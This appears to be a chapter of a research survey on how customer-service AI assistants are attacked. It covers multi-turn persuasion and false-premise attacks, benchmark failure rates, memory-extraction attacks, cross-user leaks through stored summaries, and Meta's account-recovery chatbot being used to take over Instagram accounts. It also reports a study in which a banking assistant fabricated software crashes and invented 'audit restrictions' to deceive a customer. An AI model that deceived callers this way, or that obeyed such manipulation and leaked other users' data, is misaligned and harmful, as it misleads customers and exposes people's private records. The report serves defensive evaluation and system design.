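The formula overestimates the success of repeated attempts in every row because failures are concentrated on the same requests. Three of the 20 requests failed in all four CRAFT conversations, and eight failed with all four callers who used no strategy. With only 20 requests, each one accounts for five percentage points. When the assistant ran on Qwen2.5-70B, however, CRAFT succeeded on all 20 requests within four tries.

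Insistence, which meant repeating the request after each refusal, gained only five points over having no strategy. Planning gained far more. Removing the part of CRAFT that invents a false premise cut its success rate in one conversation from 70.0% to 46.6%, and removing the part that reads the policy cut it to 55.0%. Removing the part that conceals awkward facts had the smallest effect, lowering it by 2.5 points. However, CRAFT had the full policy, while a real caller can read an airline's published fare conditions but usually not its instructions to staff.

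Persistence appears to matter somewhat more in the transcripts. A false claim that the assistant had rejected often succeeded when the attacker repeated it later in the conversation. But once the assistant had recognised the caller's intent or refused firmly, the attack usually made no further progress.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that change only the text the model receives. They told the model that the policy took priority over the caller, repeated the whole policy before every reply, or repeated only the passages relevant to the request. Repeating only the relevant passages worked best for a single conversation. By the fourth conversation, CRAFT had still succeeded with more than 80% of the requests on average across five models, and the differences between the defences had nearly disappeared. Against callers without a strategy, the better defences remained more effective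 through all four conversations.

For the shop's authentication rule, 6.7% of 30 requests succeeded in at least one of four conversations with GPT-4o, and 46.7% did with Qwen2.5-70B. In a single conversation, the rates were 2.5% and 31.7%. The same attacker and assistant, both running on GPT-4o, produced a success rate of 85% at the airline but 6.7% in the shop. A likely reason is that the shop's rule required one definite step, using a verification tool, while the airline's rules often depended on facts that the caller could lie about.

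### A hundred turns of polite questions

While CRAFT is designed to make an assistant take an action, *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tests whether a patient questioner can make one reveal private information. Its method, Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL), has three participants: an assistant that holds a person's file, an attacker that tries to extract one item from it, and an auditor that has the true answer and monitors the conversation.

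The assistant had the file in its context, along with a list of what it could and could not share. In one scenario, it represented a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. It could discuss the patient's treatment and current conditions, but not the family's medical history or the patient's mental health. In the other, it used a candidate's calendar to arrange a job interview. It could share only free slots, and the secrets were confidential meetings and interviews with other employers.

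The attacker was another language model, which was told the situation but not shown the file. Before each message, one part reviewed the conversation and made a plan. The plan was a series of three to six smaller goals in one version and only the next move in the other. A second part turned the plan into a polite question that suited the supposed task. Das and colleagues sorted the attacker's moves by type. Pointed questions on related matters made up 40% to 50%, general questions and plain requests for the secret made up 20% to 30% each, and false claims of authority were rare.

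After every turn, the auditor checked for explicit leaks, in which the assistant states the protected fact, and implicit leaks, in which it gives enough hints for the attacker to infer the fact. For example, one assistant mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. To test such an inference, the attacker guessed again 20 times, each time with a different part of the conversation left out. The guess counted as a leak if at least 90% of these answers agreed and the answer was right. People who checked the auditor's verdicts on explicit leaks found no false alarms and only a few missed leaks.

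All three participants normally ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model of moderate size. Each test covered 20 fictional people and allowed up to 100 turns. The highest leak rate for these attackers was 75% of conversations, when the attacker that planned one move at a time sought family medical history. The attacker with several goals reached 65% for the same information. Other job interviews leaked in 55% of conversations with either attacker, and confidential meetings in 35% or 45%, depending on the attacker. When implicit leaks are also counted, mental-health conditions came out in 60% to 70% of conversations. In the ordinary conversations that Das and colleagues ran for comparison, the assistant usually finished its task within two to five turns and leaked nothing.

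The attacker succeeded more often when it ran on a larger model. With the assistant unchanged, family history leaked in 55% of conversations when the attacker's model had 8 billion parameters, 65% with 32 billion and 90% with 70 billion. Each rate comes from only 20 conversations, so the first two differ by just two leaks. The 32-billion model also came from a different model family than the other two, so size may not explain all of the differences. Still, the increase from 11 leaks with the smallest model to 18 with the largest is hard to attribute to chance alone. Operators choose their models partly for price and speed, and a prober can use a larger one.

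The leaks were not spread evenly over the hundred turns. Das and colleagues measured their timing by running the repeated-attempts formula backwards. If a share P of conversations has leaked by turn t, the average chance of a leak per turn so far is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/t)

If 40% of conversations have leaked by turn 20, for example, the rate is 2.5% per turn. If no more leak by turn 100, the rate drops to 0.5%. In the test on confidential meetings, the rate for the attacker with several goals peaked after about 10 to 20 exchanges and then declined. The other attacker's rate started high and fell.

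Das and colleagues suggest that the attacker runs out of ideas and that the assistant becomes more cautious once the attacker's intent is obvious. The same curve would appear even if neither changed, because people whose secrets are easy to extract drop out of the count early and later turns contain a growing share of hard cases. If half the files had a 4% chance of leaking per turn and the other half had none, for example, the measured rate would still fall. Twenty conversations are too few to separate these explanations, and Das and colleagues concede that the turns are not independent.

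Other work also finds that later turns yield less. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) scripted 20-turn exchanges in systems of several models and found that most disclosures came early. Requests to confirm something led to disclosure in 25.9% of turns, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of question. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models hold cooperative conversations in which neither was trying to extract anything. The models disclosed up to three times as much private information over six turns as over one, so the five additional turns together added at most twice as much as a single turn had produced.

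In the mental-health test, persistent questioning also led the attacker to diagnose a mental-health condition in every patient who had none, because it mistook the assistant's general remarks about anxiety or depression for hints. A prober who keeps asking is therefore likely to get an answer, whether or not it is true.

### More tries or a better conversation?

Das and colleagues also gave an older attack, which sends unconnected single messages, a hundred tries at each file. It obtained the family history in 15% of cases and nothing from the calendars. An earlier conversational attack obtained the family history in 55% of cases and also got nothing from the calendars. Compared with CMPL's 65% to 75%, these results seem to prove that a conversation achieves more than the same number of separate attempts.

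The comparison is less fair than it seems, because the researchers chose the assistant's safety instructions for how well they held up against that same single-message attack. The single messages also took no account of earlier replies, so the two attackers differed in what they could learn as well as in how they asked. Still, the result shows that a defence can pass a test with single messages and then soon fail in a conversation.

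Most of the wider dispute concerns jailbreaks, in which the attacker wants forbidden text from a model and no customer records are involved. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success in 86% of cases over five turns, against 35% with a single message, and attributes the difference to gradually steering the conversation. But five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once in 88% of cases, so the extra tries alone could explain the difference. They probably don't, because real attempts are seldom independent, but confirming this would require a test with five separate messages. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects more generally that comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

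*MultiBreak* (2026) argues that conversation matters. It compares one multi-turn attempt with one single-message attempt at the same kind of goal, and finds that success rises with the number of turns. This comparison excludes repeated runs, but a six-turn conversation still sends six messages, while a single-message attempt sends only one.

*M2S* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It condensed jailbreak conversations into single messages, which worked about as well as the originals and sometimes better. So the back-and-forth is not essential once the attacker knows what to write. This fits Zhang's customer-service test, where split requests succeeded even though everything arrived in one message. But condensing a conversation requires having a finished one, and a caller who starts with nothing may need the back-and-forth to find out which claims the assistant accepts.

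In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. They ran each attack first with its original settings, with up to 50 messages, and then with a limit of ten messages, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Under the tighter limits, Chain of Attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, and that of X-Teaming, which plans several approaches in advance, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo, which starts on a harmless topic and escalates by referring to the model's own answers, stayed at about 24%.

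How success was judged mattered even more for some attacks. One attack, which works through a series of small concessions, had a success rate of 71.1% against GPT-5 according to the attack's own judge, but 12.0% when three judges had to agree.

Under both restrictions, Crescendo and X-Teaming were the top two attacks on all four models compared. They are also the two attacks that base each message on the previous reply. This suggests that much of the benefit of a conversation to an attacker is information about what works. A caller can use that information in a new chat, where the earlier refusals are no longer in the context, so retries, rewordings and conversation are harder to separate in practice than in theory. However, *MT-JailBench* includes no single-message attack with the same budget, so it does not show how much the conversation itself contributes.

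### Newer models and a harmless first request

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2026 as customer-service assistants in a simulated shop. The assistant has 33 tools and a written policy, and the caller, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, sees neither. The caller has a story, a personality and a set of tactics to work through as the assistant refuses, such as urgency, claimed authority or a colleague's supposed approval.

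The 153 tasks cover 17 kinds of forbidden request, each in nine versions with different names and orders. The table gives the share of scored conversations in which the assistant failed. The first column is for a caller with the same facts and goal but no planned tactics.

| Model in the assistant | No planned tactics | Story and tactics | Story and tactics after a harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
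| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

These figures overstate how often the caller got what it wanted, because an assistant also fails if it resists the forbidden request but then does not complete a permitted one. Some conversations end with a permitted request, and an assistant that has become suspicious may refuse it. The nine versions of each task are nearly identical, so the results cover closer to 17 distinct situations than 153.

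With that allowance, the newer models are still far from immune to repeated questioning, though it is far from certain to work. Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 72% of the conversations in the middle column correctly from beginning to end. No conversation in the first two columns reached the 50-step limit, so where the assistant held out, the caller had run out of tactics rather than steps.

A gradual approach did not help by itself either. Hashemi Rad and colleagues adapted Crescendo to the same tasks, and it caused failures in an average of 20.3% of conversations across the six assistants, almost the same as the 20.5% for a caller with no planned tactics. The stories written for each situation averaged 39.3%. Spreading such a story over more and shorter messages did not raise Mistral's failure rate. As with CRAFT, a convincing false account helped more than extra turns.

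The last column is the best evidence that a conversation can add something that retries lack. Here the caller first completed an honest, unrelated task, such as naming a registered person to collect an order, then began the attack in the same conversation. The average failure rate rose by 17 points, to 56.3%, even though the harmless task gave the caller no new rights and was not a step towards the forbidden request.

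Hashemi Rad and colleagues think that the harmless first task builds trust. To test whether length alone was responsible, they compared these conversations with attacks of similar length that had no harmless task, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral. The failure rate was 57.2% with the harmless task and 39.9% without it. They also sent the whole policy again just before the attack, in case the model had lost track of it, but the failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini barely changed, from 50.4% to 51.3%. The increase appeared in 13 of the 17 situations.

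"Trust" may still be too specific a word, because a second task leaves more orders, names and completed actions in the context, and a model could mix these up without having been persuaded. The overall failure rate counts both forbidden actions and unfinished permitted ones, so it doesn't show whether the assistant was persuaded or confused.

Here too, repeated questioning could succeed despite either of the checks on tool calls that Kang and colleagues had compared, ToolGuard and PolicyGuard. In tests without the harmless first task, versions adapted to this shop lowered the average failure rate from 39.3% to 30.9% and 29.9% respectively. For Claude Opus 4.8, each lowered it by less than three percentage points. Code such as ToolGuard's reduces p to zero only for the rules that it covers and has the facts to check.

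An operator could instead start every new task with an empty context, so that an earlier harmless request could not help a later attack succeed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did not test this. Clearing the context would also erase the earlier refusals, so the assistant would have no record that a caller had just failed nine times, unless other software kept count.

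## Requests for summaries of earlier sessions and other callers' accounts

Clearing the context before each task protects Ben only if the assistant hasn't kept his conversation somewhere else. Many assistants do keep it, usually as a summary, so that a customer who rings back doesn't have to explain everything again. If Ana asks for a summary of the previous caller's session, she can get a true one only if the software puts Ben's summary, or the notes behind it, into her session's context and the model then passes it on against its instructions.

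### How a conversation becomes a memory

Ben rings on Monday to dispute a late fee. After the session, the software has a model condense the transcript into a short note, such as "disputes £12 late fee, was in hospital when payment fell due". It stores the note with a date and, ideally, the customer's identity, and computes an embedding of the note, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a customer writes later in the week, the software computes an embedding of the new message and copies the few stored notes closest to it into the model's context.

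Another caller's text can get in at any of these steps. The assistant may write a lesson from Ben's call into notes meant for everyone, as in the research group's shared playbook that Bhattarai and Vu describe. The software may merge similar notes from several customers. It may also search everyone's notes at once, which is an easy mistake to make because similarity scores don't depend on whose note it is. If Ana asks what she said about "the late fee", Ben's note might score 0.91 for similarity and her own note about a late card only 0.74. The model then receives Ben's note with her question and will probably treat the note as hers, even though Ana has not attacked the system.

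*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval, where a search of one shared store returned another user's entries. In experiments with invented users, any one of three measures blocked the leak: dividing the store by user, restricting the search to entries the user owns, or checking who owns each result before passing it to the model. Ordinary software can do all three, so none depends on the model to withhold another user's data.

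Summarising a session can also change what the caller claimed. If Ana says she more or less handles Ben's banking, the summary may record that she manages his account. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers questioned the assistant in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had. A lie that achieved nothing in one call could therefore appear in a later one as part of the bank's own records. Summaries can include the words "the caller said", but the bank should keep the list of people who may act on an account in its permission system.

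### Leaks that nobody asked for

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of strangers' conversations in their own history lists. The titles are very short summaries, and they appeared without anyone tricking the model. OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch user data from a cache, a store of recently used results. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection and could be sent to the next user who made a request. OpenAI said the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

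The model was not involved, so training it to refuse would have changed nothing. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes a related fault in caches that reuse a model's answers. Such a cache compares a new question with earlier ones and, if one is similar enough, returns the stored answer. Customers all ask for their balance in nearly the same words, so one customer could get another's balance. The post recommends including the tenant, the client whose data the system holds, in every cache key. For a bank's assistant, the key must identify the individual customer, since a company that runs the cache may count the whole bank as one tenant.

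Probing is also a poor way to find these faults, because they depend on two customers' requests coinciding in time or wording. A tester who asks many carefully designed questions when few customers are using the chatbot may see nothing wrong.

### Extracting a memory by asking

When a chatbot searches notes pooled from many callers, a caller can choose questions to bring up other people's notes. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, cite MEXTRA, an attack that recovered private exchanges from an assistant's memory through questions alone. According to Lin and colleagues, ADAM, an attack published by Lyu and colleagues in 2026, uses the replies so far to estimate what else the memory contains, then adapts its next questions to that estimate.

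ADAM's attack success rate is the share of attempts that recover at least one record the attacker had not seen before, so it is a poor measure of how much of the store leaks. An attacker whose fifty attempts each produce one new record from a store of 10,000 has a success rate of 100% but has obtained only 0.5% of the records. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)*, an automatically compiled score table, lists ADAM at 81 and 90 on two measures with ChatGPT-4, and MEXTRA at 39 and 43. The table doesn't define the measures, so it supports little more than the claim that ADAM is the stronger attack.

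Some attackers only need to confirm that a record exists. Lin and colleagues describe another method, which tests whether a known item is in an assistant's memory. If Ana discovers that Ben has contacted the bank's debt advisers, the disclosure could be damaging even without the details of what he told them.

These attacks can expose other people's notes only if the software searches those notes. If it searches only Ana's notes, she can recover only what she told the bank herself.

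### What models do with secrets they can read

If Ben's note reaches Ana's context, only the model can withhold it, and the evidence that models do this reliably is weak. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, an assistant revealed protected family history under persistent questioning in up to 75% of conversations. *MAGPIE* (2025) had several models negotiate while each held private information. Without an explicit instruction to protect that information, GPT-5 had a leakage rate of 35.1%, the lowest of the models tested. Adding the instruction reduced its rate to 25.0%. GPT-4's rate fell from 61.4% to 56.0%, and the rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about five percentage points or less.

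Negotiation encourages disclosure in ways that a bank's customer service doesn't, and all of these models are now old. But the comparison between instructions is directly relevant to customer service, where many operators' only protection is a sentence in the system prompt. In *MAGPIE*, such a sentence reduced leakage somewhat, but most of it remained.

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*. They gave teams of models two tasks in one session, planted private strings of text in the first task and looked for them in the output of the second. Over 228 tasks, 2.6% of the strings reappeared with GPT 4.1 mini, 4.7% with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 4.9% with Llama 3.1 8B, all of them small or older models. The customer-service equivalent would be a shop tablet on which one customer's chat continues from where the previous customer's stopped.

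The difference is partly due to how the studies counted leaks. Mazumder and colleagues counted only exact copies, so a model that paraphrased the secret passed. *MAGPIE* also counted partial leaks, which were far more common than full ones. For GPT-4 without an explicit instruction, the rates were 48.8% for partial leaks and 11.0% for full leaks.

Joint accounts and shared phones make the model's task harder because it must track what each person is allowed to know. *MuPPET* (2026) found that models leak substantially more information in conversations with several people than in one-to-one conversations, the setting most earlier tests used. Smaller open-weight models, which organisations can run on their own machines and often prefer for sensitive data, were the most vulnerable. Existing defences only partly reduced the leaks and made the assistants less useful.

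### Why summaries are a hard case

A good summary keeps the important points of a conversation, which are often private. For example, Ben paid late because he was in hospital, and the next employee can't judge his complaint without knowing that.

The widely repeated claim that models leak secrets in about 40% of multi-party meeting summaries despite privacy instructions most probably comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023). In that paper's hardest test, a meeting opens with talk of a secret that one attendee, X, is not supposed to know. The model then writes either a summary for all the attendees or a list of tasks for X alone. Every model tested leaked the secret fairly often, and more often in the summaries than in the task lists. The paper suggests the difference arises because the task list names X as its reader, whereas a model writing for "all attendees" has to infer that X is among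 them.

The 40% figure therefore describes models from 2023 and depends on how one counts leaks. The paper ran each case ten times and reported both the average and the worst result. A meeting whose secret gets out in four of the ten summaries counts as 40% in the average but as a complete leak in the worst case. The average is the better guide for a summary that an operator writes once and stores, while the worst case is closer for one that a caller can request repeatedly.

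*1-2-3 Check* (2025) divides the same task between several models. One lists what happened in the meeting, another sorts the items into private and public, and a third writes the summary. This separates the privacy decision from the writing, but what counts as private still depends on who will read the summary. A session summary might later go to Ben, a member of staff or a search index, and no single list of private items is right for all of them.

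A summary can also reveal something nobody said. Suppose Ben asks in March why the bank blocked his payment to a clinic, and in May asks for smaller loan instalments because he will be off work for six weeks. He never says he is ill, but a summary of the year might include that inference. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this with 288 synthetic cases in which the sensitive link appears only when records from several sessions are combined. Assistants sometimes stated the link during ordinary tasks that did not require it. The connections between memories mattered more than the individual facts in them. A filter that searches the draft summary for account numbers or phrases from the transcript would miss such a link.

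Still, *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising substantially reduced the stored information an attacker could extract, though it also slightly reduced personalisation. The two findings are compatible because a summary can leave out the card number and exact dates a fraudster wants, yet may add the diagnosis an inquisitive relative is looking for.

Checking only a chatbot's replies would miss many leaks of private data. In *AgentLeak* (2026), El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah ran 1,000 scenarios in which a coordinating model assigned work to others. Private data leaked into 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of the messages between models. A support system in which one model handles billing and another handles complaints has the same hidden channels, and private data in the shared memory can appear in a later session.

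### Private facts planted in a shared memory

The most encouraging result comes from a November 2026 test of MIXUA, a memory system that shares useful lessons between users and keeps private facts with their owners. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) built MIXUA and tested it with five invented users and seven combinations of recent models and agent software, mostly on programming and spreadsheet tasks.

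Each user had nine items of identifying information and one fact for every category in a privacy survey by the Pew Research Center. What counted as private varied between users, based on real people's answers to the survey. The researchers put these facts into files with neutral names among each task's materials. For instance, they named a half-completed loan application "form.txt", which the agent might open while looking around. They then searched the parts of the memory other users could read, and at most 0.02% of these searches found a planted fact.

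MIXUA splits the record of each task into a reusable stream and a protected one, and gives them to two writers that work in isolation. A note made from the protected stream can go only into its owner's memory, so the low figure does not depend on a model judging what is private. This rule does not protect private information that ends up in the reusable stream.

The test was also easier to pass than the figure suggests. In the main experiment, the agents opened a planted file in only 11% to 26% of attempts with MIXUA, and a fact that an agent never read could not leak. Nobody questioned the assistant to extract the facts, either. Preferences are a better guide to what happens to things users actually say. The researchers had each user state some, such as a date format, and later found them in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of searches, depending on the version of MIXUA. When they let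 protected material into a memory that all users of one agent shared, the rate was 26.3%. An assistant that stores a date format under the wrong customer could do the same with sensitive information, such as a hospital stay.

The results also show why operators are tempted to share memories across users. By the third round, agents without a memory passed 72.0% of the tasks. A memory private to each pair of user and agent raised this to 77.6%, and the best version of MIXUA raised it to 89.8%. The gain may be smaller in customer service, because a company can put general lessons in a help article instead of storing them as memories of particular callers. Wang and colleagues work at or with Amazon's cloud division, and no outside group has yet repeated the test.

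### A real record or an invented one?

Some of the leaks that probers publish will be text the chatbot made up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a study from J.P. Morgan's research group, describes an especially convincing example. During an early trial of a banking assistant based on GPT-4o, a tester threatened that the connection would "die" unless the assistant handed over some information. The assistant responded three times with what looked like a software crash, including memory addresses. When the tester offered a one-time password instead, it carried on as normal. According to the paper, no such error existed anywhere in the system. The addresses, as printed, contain the letter w, which does not occur in the hexadecimal numbers used for real addresses.

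The researchers then tried to produce the behaviour deliberately. They gave the assistant rules that made the customer's request impossible to fulfil, and had a second model play an increasingly frustrated customer. They gradually ruled out honest responses, such as admitting that it was an AI or referring the customer to another department. The assistant invented obstacles in six of eight 60-turn conversations, beginning between turn 11 and turn 32. For example, it blamed a slow "hand-off" to a billing module, though its instructions mentioned no such module. Fabrications appeared in 14 of 240 turns when some honest responses were still allowed, and in 71 of 240 when none were.

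The authors call the behaviour spontaneous, but that is too strong for the controlled tests. Some of the added instructions permitted "plausible explanations" or hinted at excuses, and the strictest setting included examples. The study covers only one old model, but its conditions are not unusual. An operator that forbids its assistant to discuss its rules, step out of its role or send customers elsewhere has ruled out the same alternatives, and a database failure can then be enough to trigger the behaviour. A caller who is told that "audit restrictions" protect Ben's file therefore can't conclude that the file exists.

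Earlier in the same experiments, while the assistant still had data in its context and could answer honestly, it fabricated nothing in 360 turns but revealed data from its instructions or the conversation 62 times. The disclosures stopped when the researchers added a dashboard that warned of violations, and the assistant began to cite invented "audit restrictions" instead. The fabrications that the paper counts began one step later, when the researchers also removed the data. An investigator who sees only the transcript can't use confident wording to tell disclosure from fabrication.

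An operator can use planted records to test whether an assistant reveals other callers' data. The operator creates a test customer, puts a distinctive fact into that customer's session and then questions the assistant from an unrelated account. Liu, Cao and colleagues do this with teams of models in *Topology Matters*. They place labelled, invented personal data in one model's memory and have another model try to extract it over several rounds. Because the researchers wrote the data, they know what a true disclosure would contain.

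How distinctive the fact is makes a great difference. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that the assistant can read other sessions, and the planted session concerns a late fee. An assistant with access would mention the fee half the time, say, while one without access would happen to invent a late fee 5% of the time. If the assistant mentions a late fee, the probability that it has access becomes

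(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 53%

If the planted fact is instead a random nine-digit reference, a chatbot inventing its answer would match it once in a billion tries, so a single match is almost conclusive evidence that the reference came from the first account's session. This holds only if the second account could not have found the reference anywhere else, including in the investigator's own messages.

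A model that summarises a conversation is likely to drop random numbers, however. An odd but meaningful detail, such as a complaint about a kettle for left-handed people, is more likely to survive. Operators can plant both, using different details in the transcript store, the summaries and the search index, so that any detail that appears in an answer also shows which of them leaked. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since the assistant may have paraphrased the detail or the questions may have missed it.

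### Keeping stored sessions apart

The strongest separation gives each customer a separate data store, so a search for one customer cannot return another's records. An operator with millions of customers may prefer a single database that restricts access to each row by owner. Either design is acceptable, according to the blog post on tianpan.co, provided that the database itself enforces the separation, because a programmer can forget to add the check to the service that queries it.

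Engineers disagree about whether the ownership filter must come before the similarity search. According to the post, filtering the results afterwards does not prevent leaks, but in the MemLeak experiments it blocked the leak. Margalit and colleagues also search first and filter second in their design. A late filter can work if every path to the model passes through it. But if the search returns only the five closest notes from a million customers and all five belong to strangers, the filter leaves Ana with none, even if her own note ranked sixth. Filtering first avoids this and keeps strangers' text out of intermediate logs and caches, so it is the better default.

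Lin and colleagues state the requirement as a formula:

R(q, π) ⊆ {m : π ∈ scope(m)}

Whatever a customer asks, the search may return only notes whose current list of permitted readers includes that customer. For example, if Ana leaves a joint account in June, the search should no longer show her a March summary that mentions the account's balance, even though she was allowed to read it when the software wrote it.

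Every summary therefore needs a label that names its owner and the sessions it came from, and the software has to keep that label when it merges or shortens notes. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula covers only the retrieval of single entries, and that a summary of several entries needs a separate check. A cautious rule is to show a merged note only to people who may read all of its sources. Under that rule, no customer could see a note that combines Ana's calls with Ben's.

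Labels help only where the software checks them. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, through its live interface. It kept client organisations apart and could trace all 50 test chains of derived notes, each four steps long, back to their writers. However, when an agent requested a note directly by its identifier, the service checked the organisation but not the narrower permission. The operator fixed this during the study. A bank's service with the same gap would keep other companies out, but it could let one customer's session read another customer's notes if the caller could supply the identifier.

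Storing less limits what any of these failures can expose. An assistant that handles 10,000 sessions a day holds 300,000 summaries if it deletes them after 30 days, and 3.65 million after a year without deletion. Assistants with memory also tend to collect more than the task needs. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found that they eventually gathered more personal attributes than assistants without memory, in every current model tested. According to Lin and colleagues, the assistants repeated or assumed what they already knew, and the users' replies confirmed it and added more. Filters reduced the leakage but also made the answers worse.

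*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* warns that deleting a note may not delete its contents, because copies can survive in summaries, embeddings and caches. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) fed invented personal details to five commercial assistants in about 3,800 conversations. Leakage fell substantially after complete deletion, but all five still revealed some of the details. Some of the remaining leakage may be guesswork, since an assistant can guess a common attribute correctly. Lin and colleagues describe a test that accounts for this by comparing an assistant that has deleted a fact with one that never received it.

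Thorough deletion can remove much more than the customer asked to delete, depending on how much conversation each summary covers. Lin and colleagues tested a system that, when it deletes a passage, also deletes every note written with that passage in view. Deleting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations removed 73.0% of the notes when each summary covered a whole session, and 3.8% when each covered four turns. The score for answering questions from the remaining notes fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. An operator that expects customers to ask for deletion is better off with many small notes than one long summary.

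A company has to keep some records for longer than the assistant needs them. In a dispute like Moffatt's, the company needs the full transcript, perhaps months later. It can keep transcripts in an archive that staff can search but the assistant cannot, while the summaries that the assistant reads expire after a few weeks.

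## When the identity or permission check fails

Separate stores of summaries protect Ben only as long as the bank knows who is calling. If Ana can pass as Ben, every ownership check will approve her requests. Engineers were dealing with false identities and careless permissions long before support chatbots used language models, and these problems still cause breaches. In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. According to Meta, this happened because its software failed to make an ordinary comparison of two email addresses.

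### What attackers asked Meta's assistant to do

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 as a faster way for people locked out of Facebook and Instagram to recover their accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the company said in March that it was extending the assistant to all accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) says that recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta credits its automated support programs with a 30% rise in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts last year.

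In a video that attackers shared on Telegram, the attacker names somebody else's account and asks the assistant to link a new email address to it. The assistant sends a code to that new address, the attacker repeats the code in the chat, and the assistant offers a button for choosing a new password. The attacker had also used a VPN to appear to be near the owner's home. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

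Repeating the code proved that someone controlled the new mailbox, but not that the mailbox belonged to the Instagram account's owner. The only other evidence of identity in the published reports is the location, which the attacker could choose. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) notes that Meta had advertised the assistant's ability to recognise a user's familiar devices and locations.

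Some attackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian material on the Obama White House's account, dormant since 2017, and on that of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Others wanted short user names, which are valuable, and claimed to have seized names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but attacks reportedly continued after that, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

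### How many accounts, and which ones held out

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) treats that figure as a minimum, but Meta regards it as a maximum. The company counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords the tool had reset and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, Meta explains that some of these people may simply have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same explanation to the national figure.

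Internal documents help narrow the range. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that the documents list about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the user names of more than 3,500. An owner who has just got an account back has little reason to rename it, so the number of real takeovers probably lies between 3,500 and 20,225. Attackers may have reset the passwords of the other 14,000 accounts without managing to log in, but the article doesn't explain them.

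Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would explain failures of that kind. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with this protection but had not got into them. Meta said the same in its letter, and the attackers said their method failed on every such account. This agreement is convincing because the attackers had no reason to protect Meta's reputation. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop them.

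Two-factor authentication worked because the assistant could reset the password but not the second factor. If Meta had also let the assistant turn off two-factor authentication for people who had lost their phones, the same request might have bypassed both. It was also optional, so it protected only owners who had already set it up.

Meta seems not to have noticed the attacks for six weeks. It discovered them on the day that instructions spread across several Telegram channels, though Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, according to 404 Media, as cited by Engadget. The 20,225 takeovers averaged about 450 a day over the 45 days. Under Meta's rule, no reset messages should have gone to addresses not on file, so a daily count of those that did would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

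### A tricked chatbot or a missing check?

Most reporters wrote that attackers had fooled the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that assistants can be persuaded and tricked as easily as human support staff. Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian article based on The Guardian's reporting.

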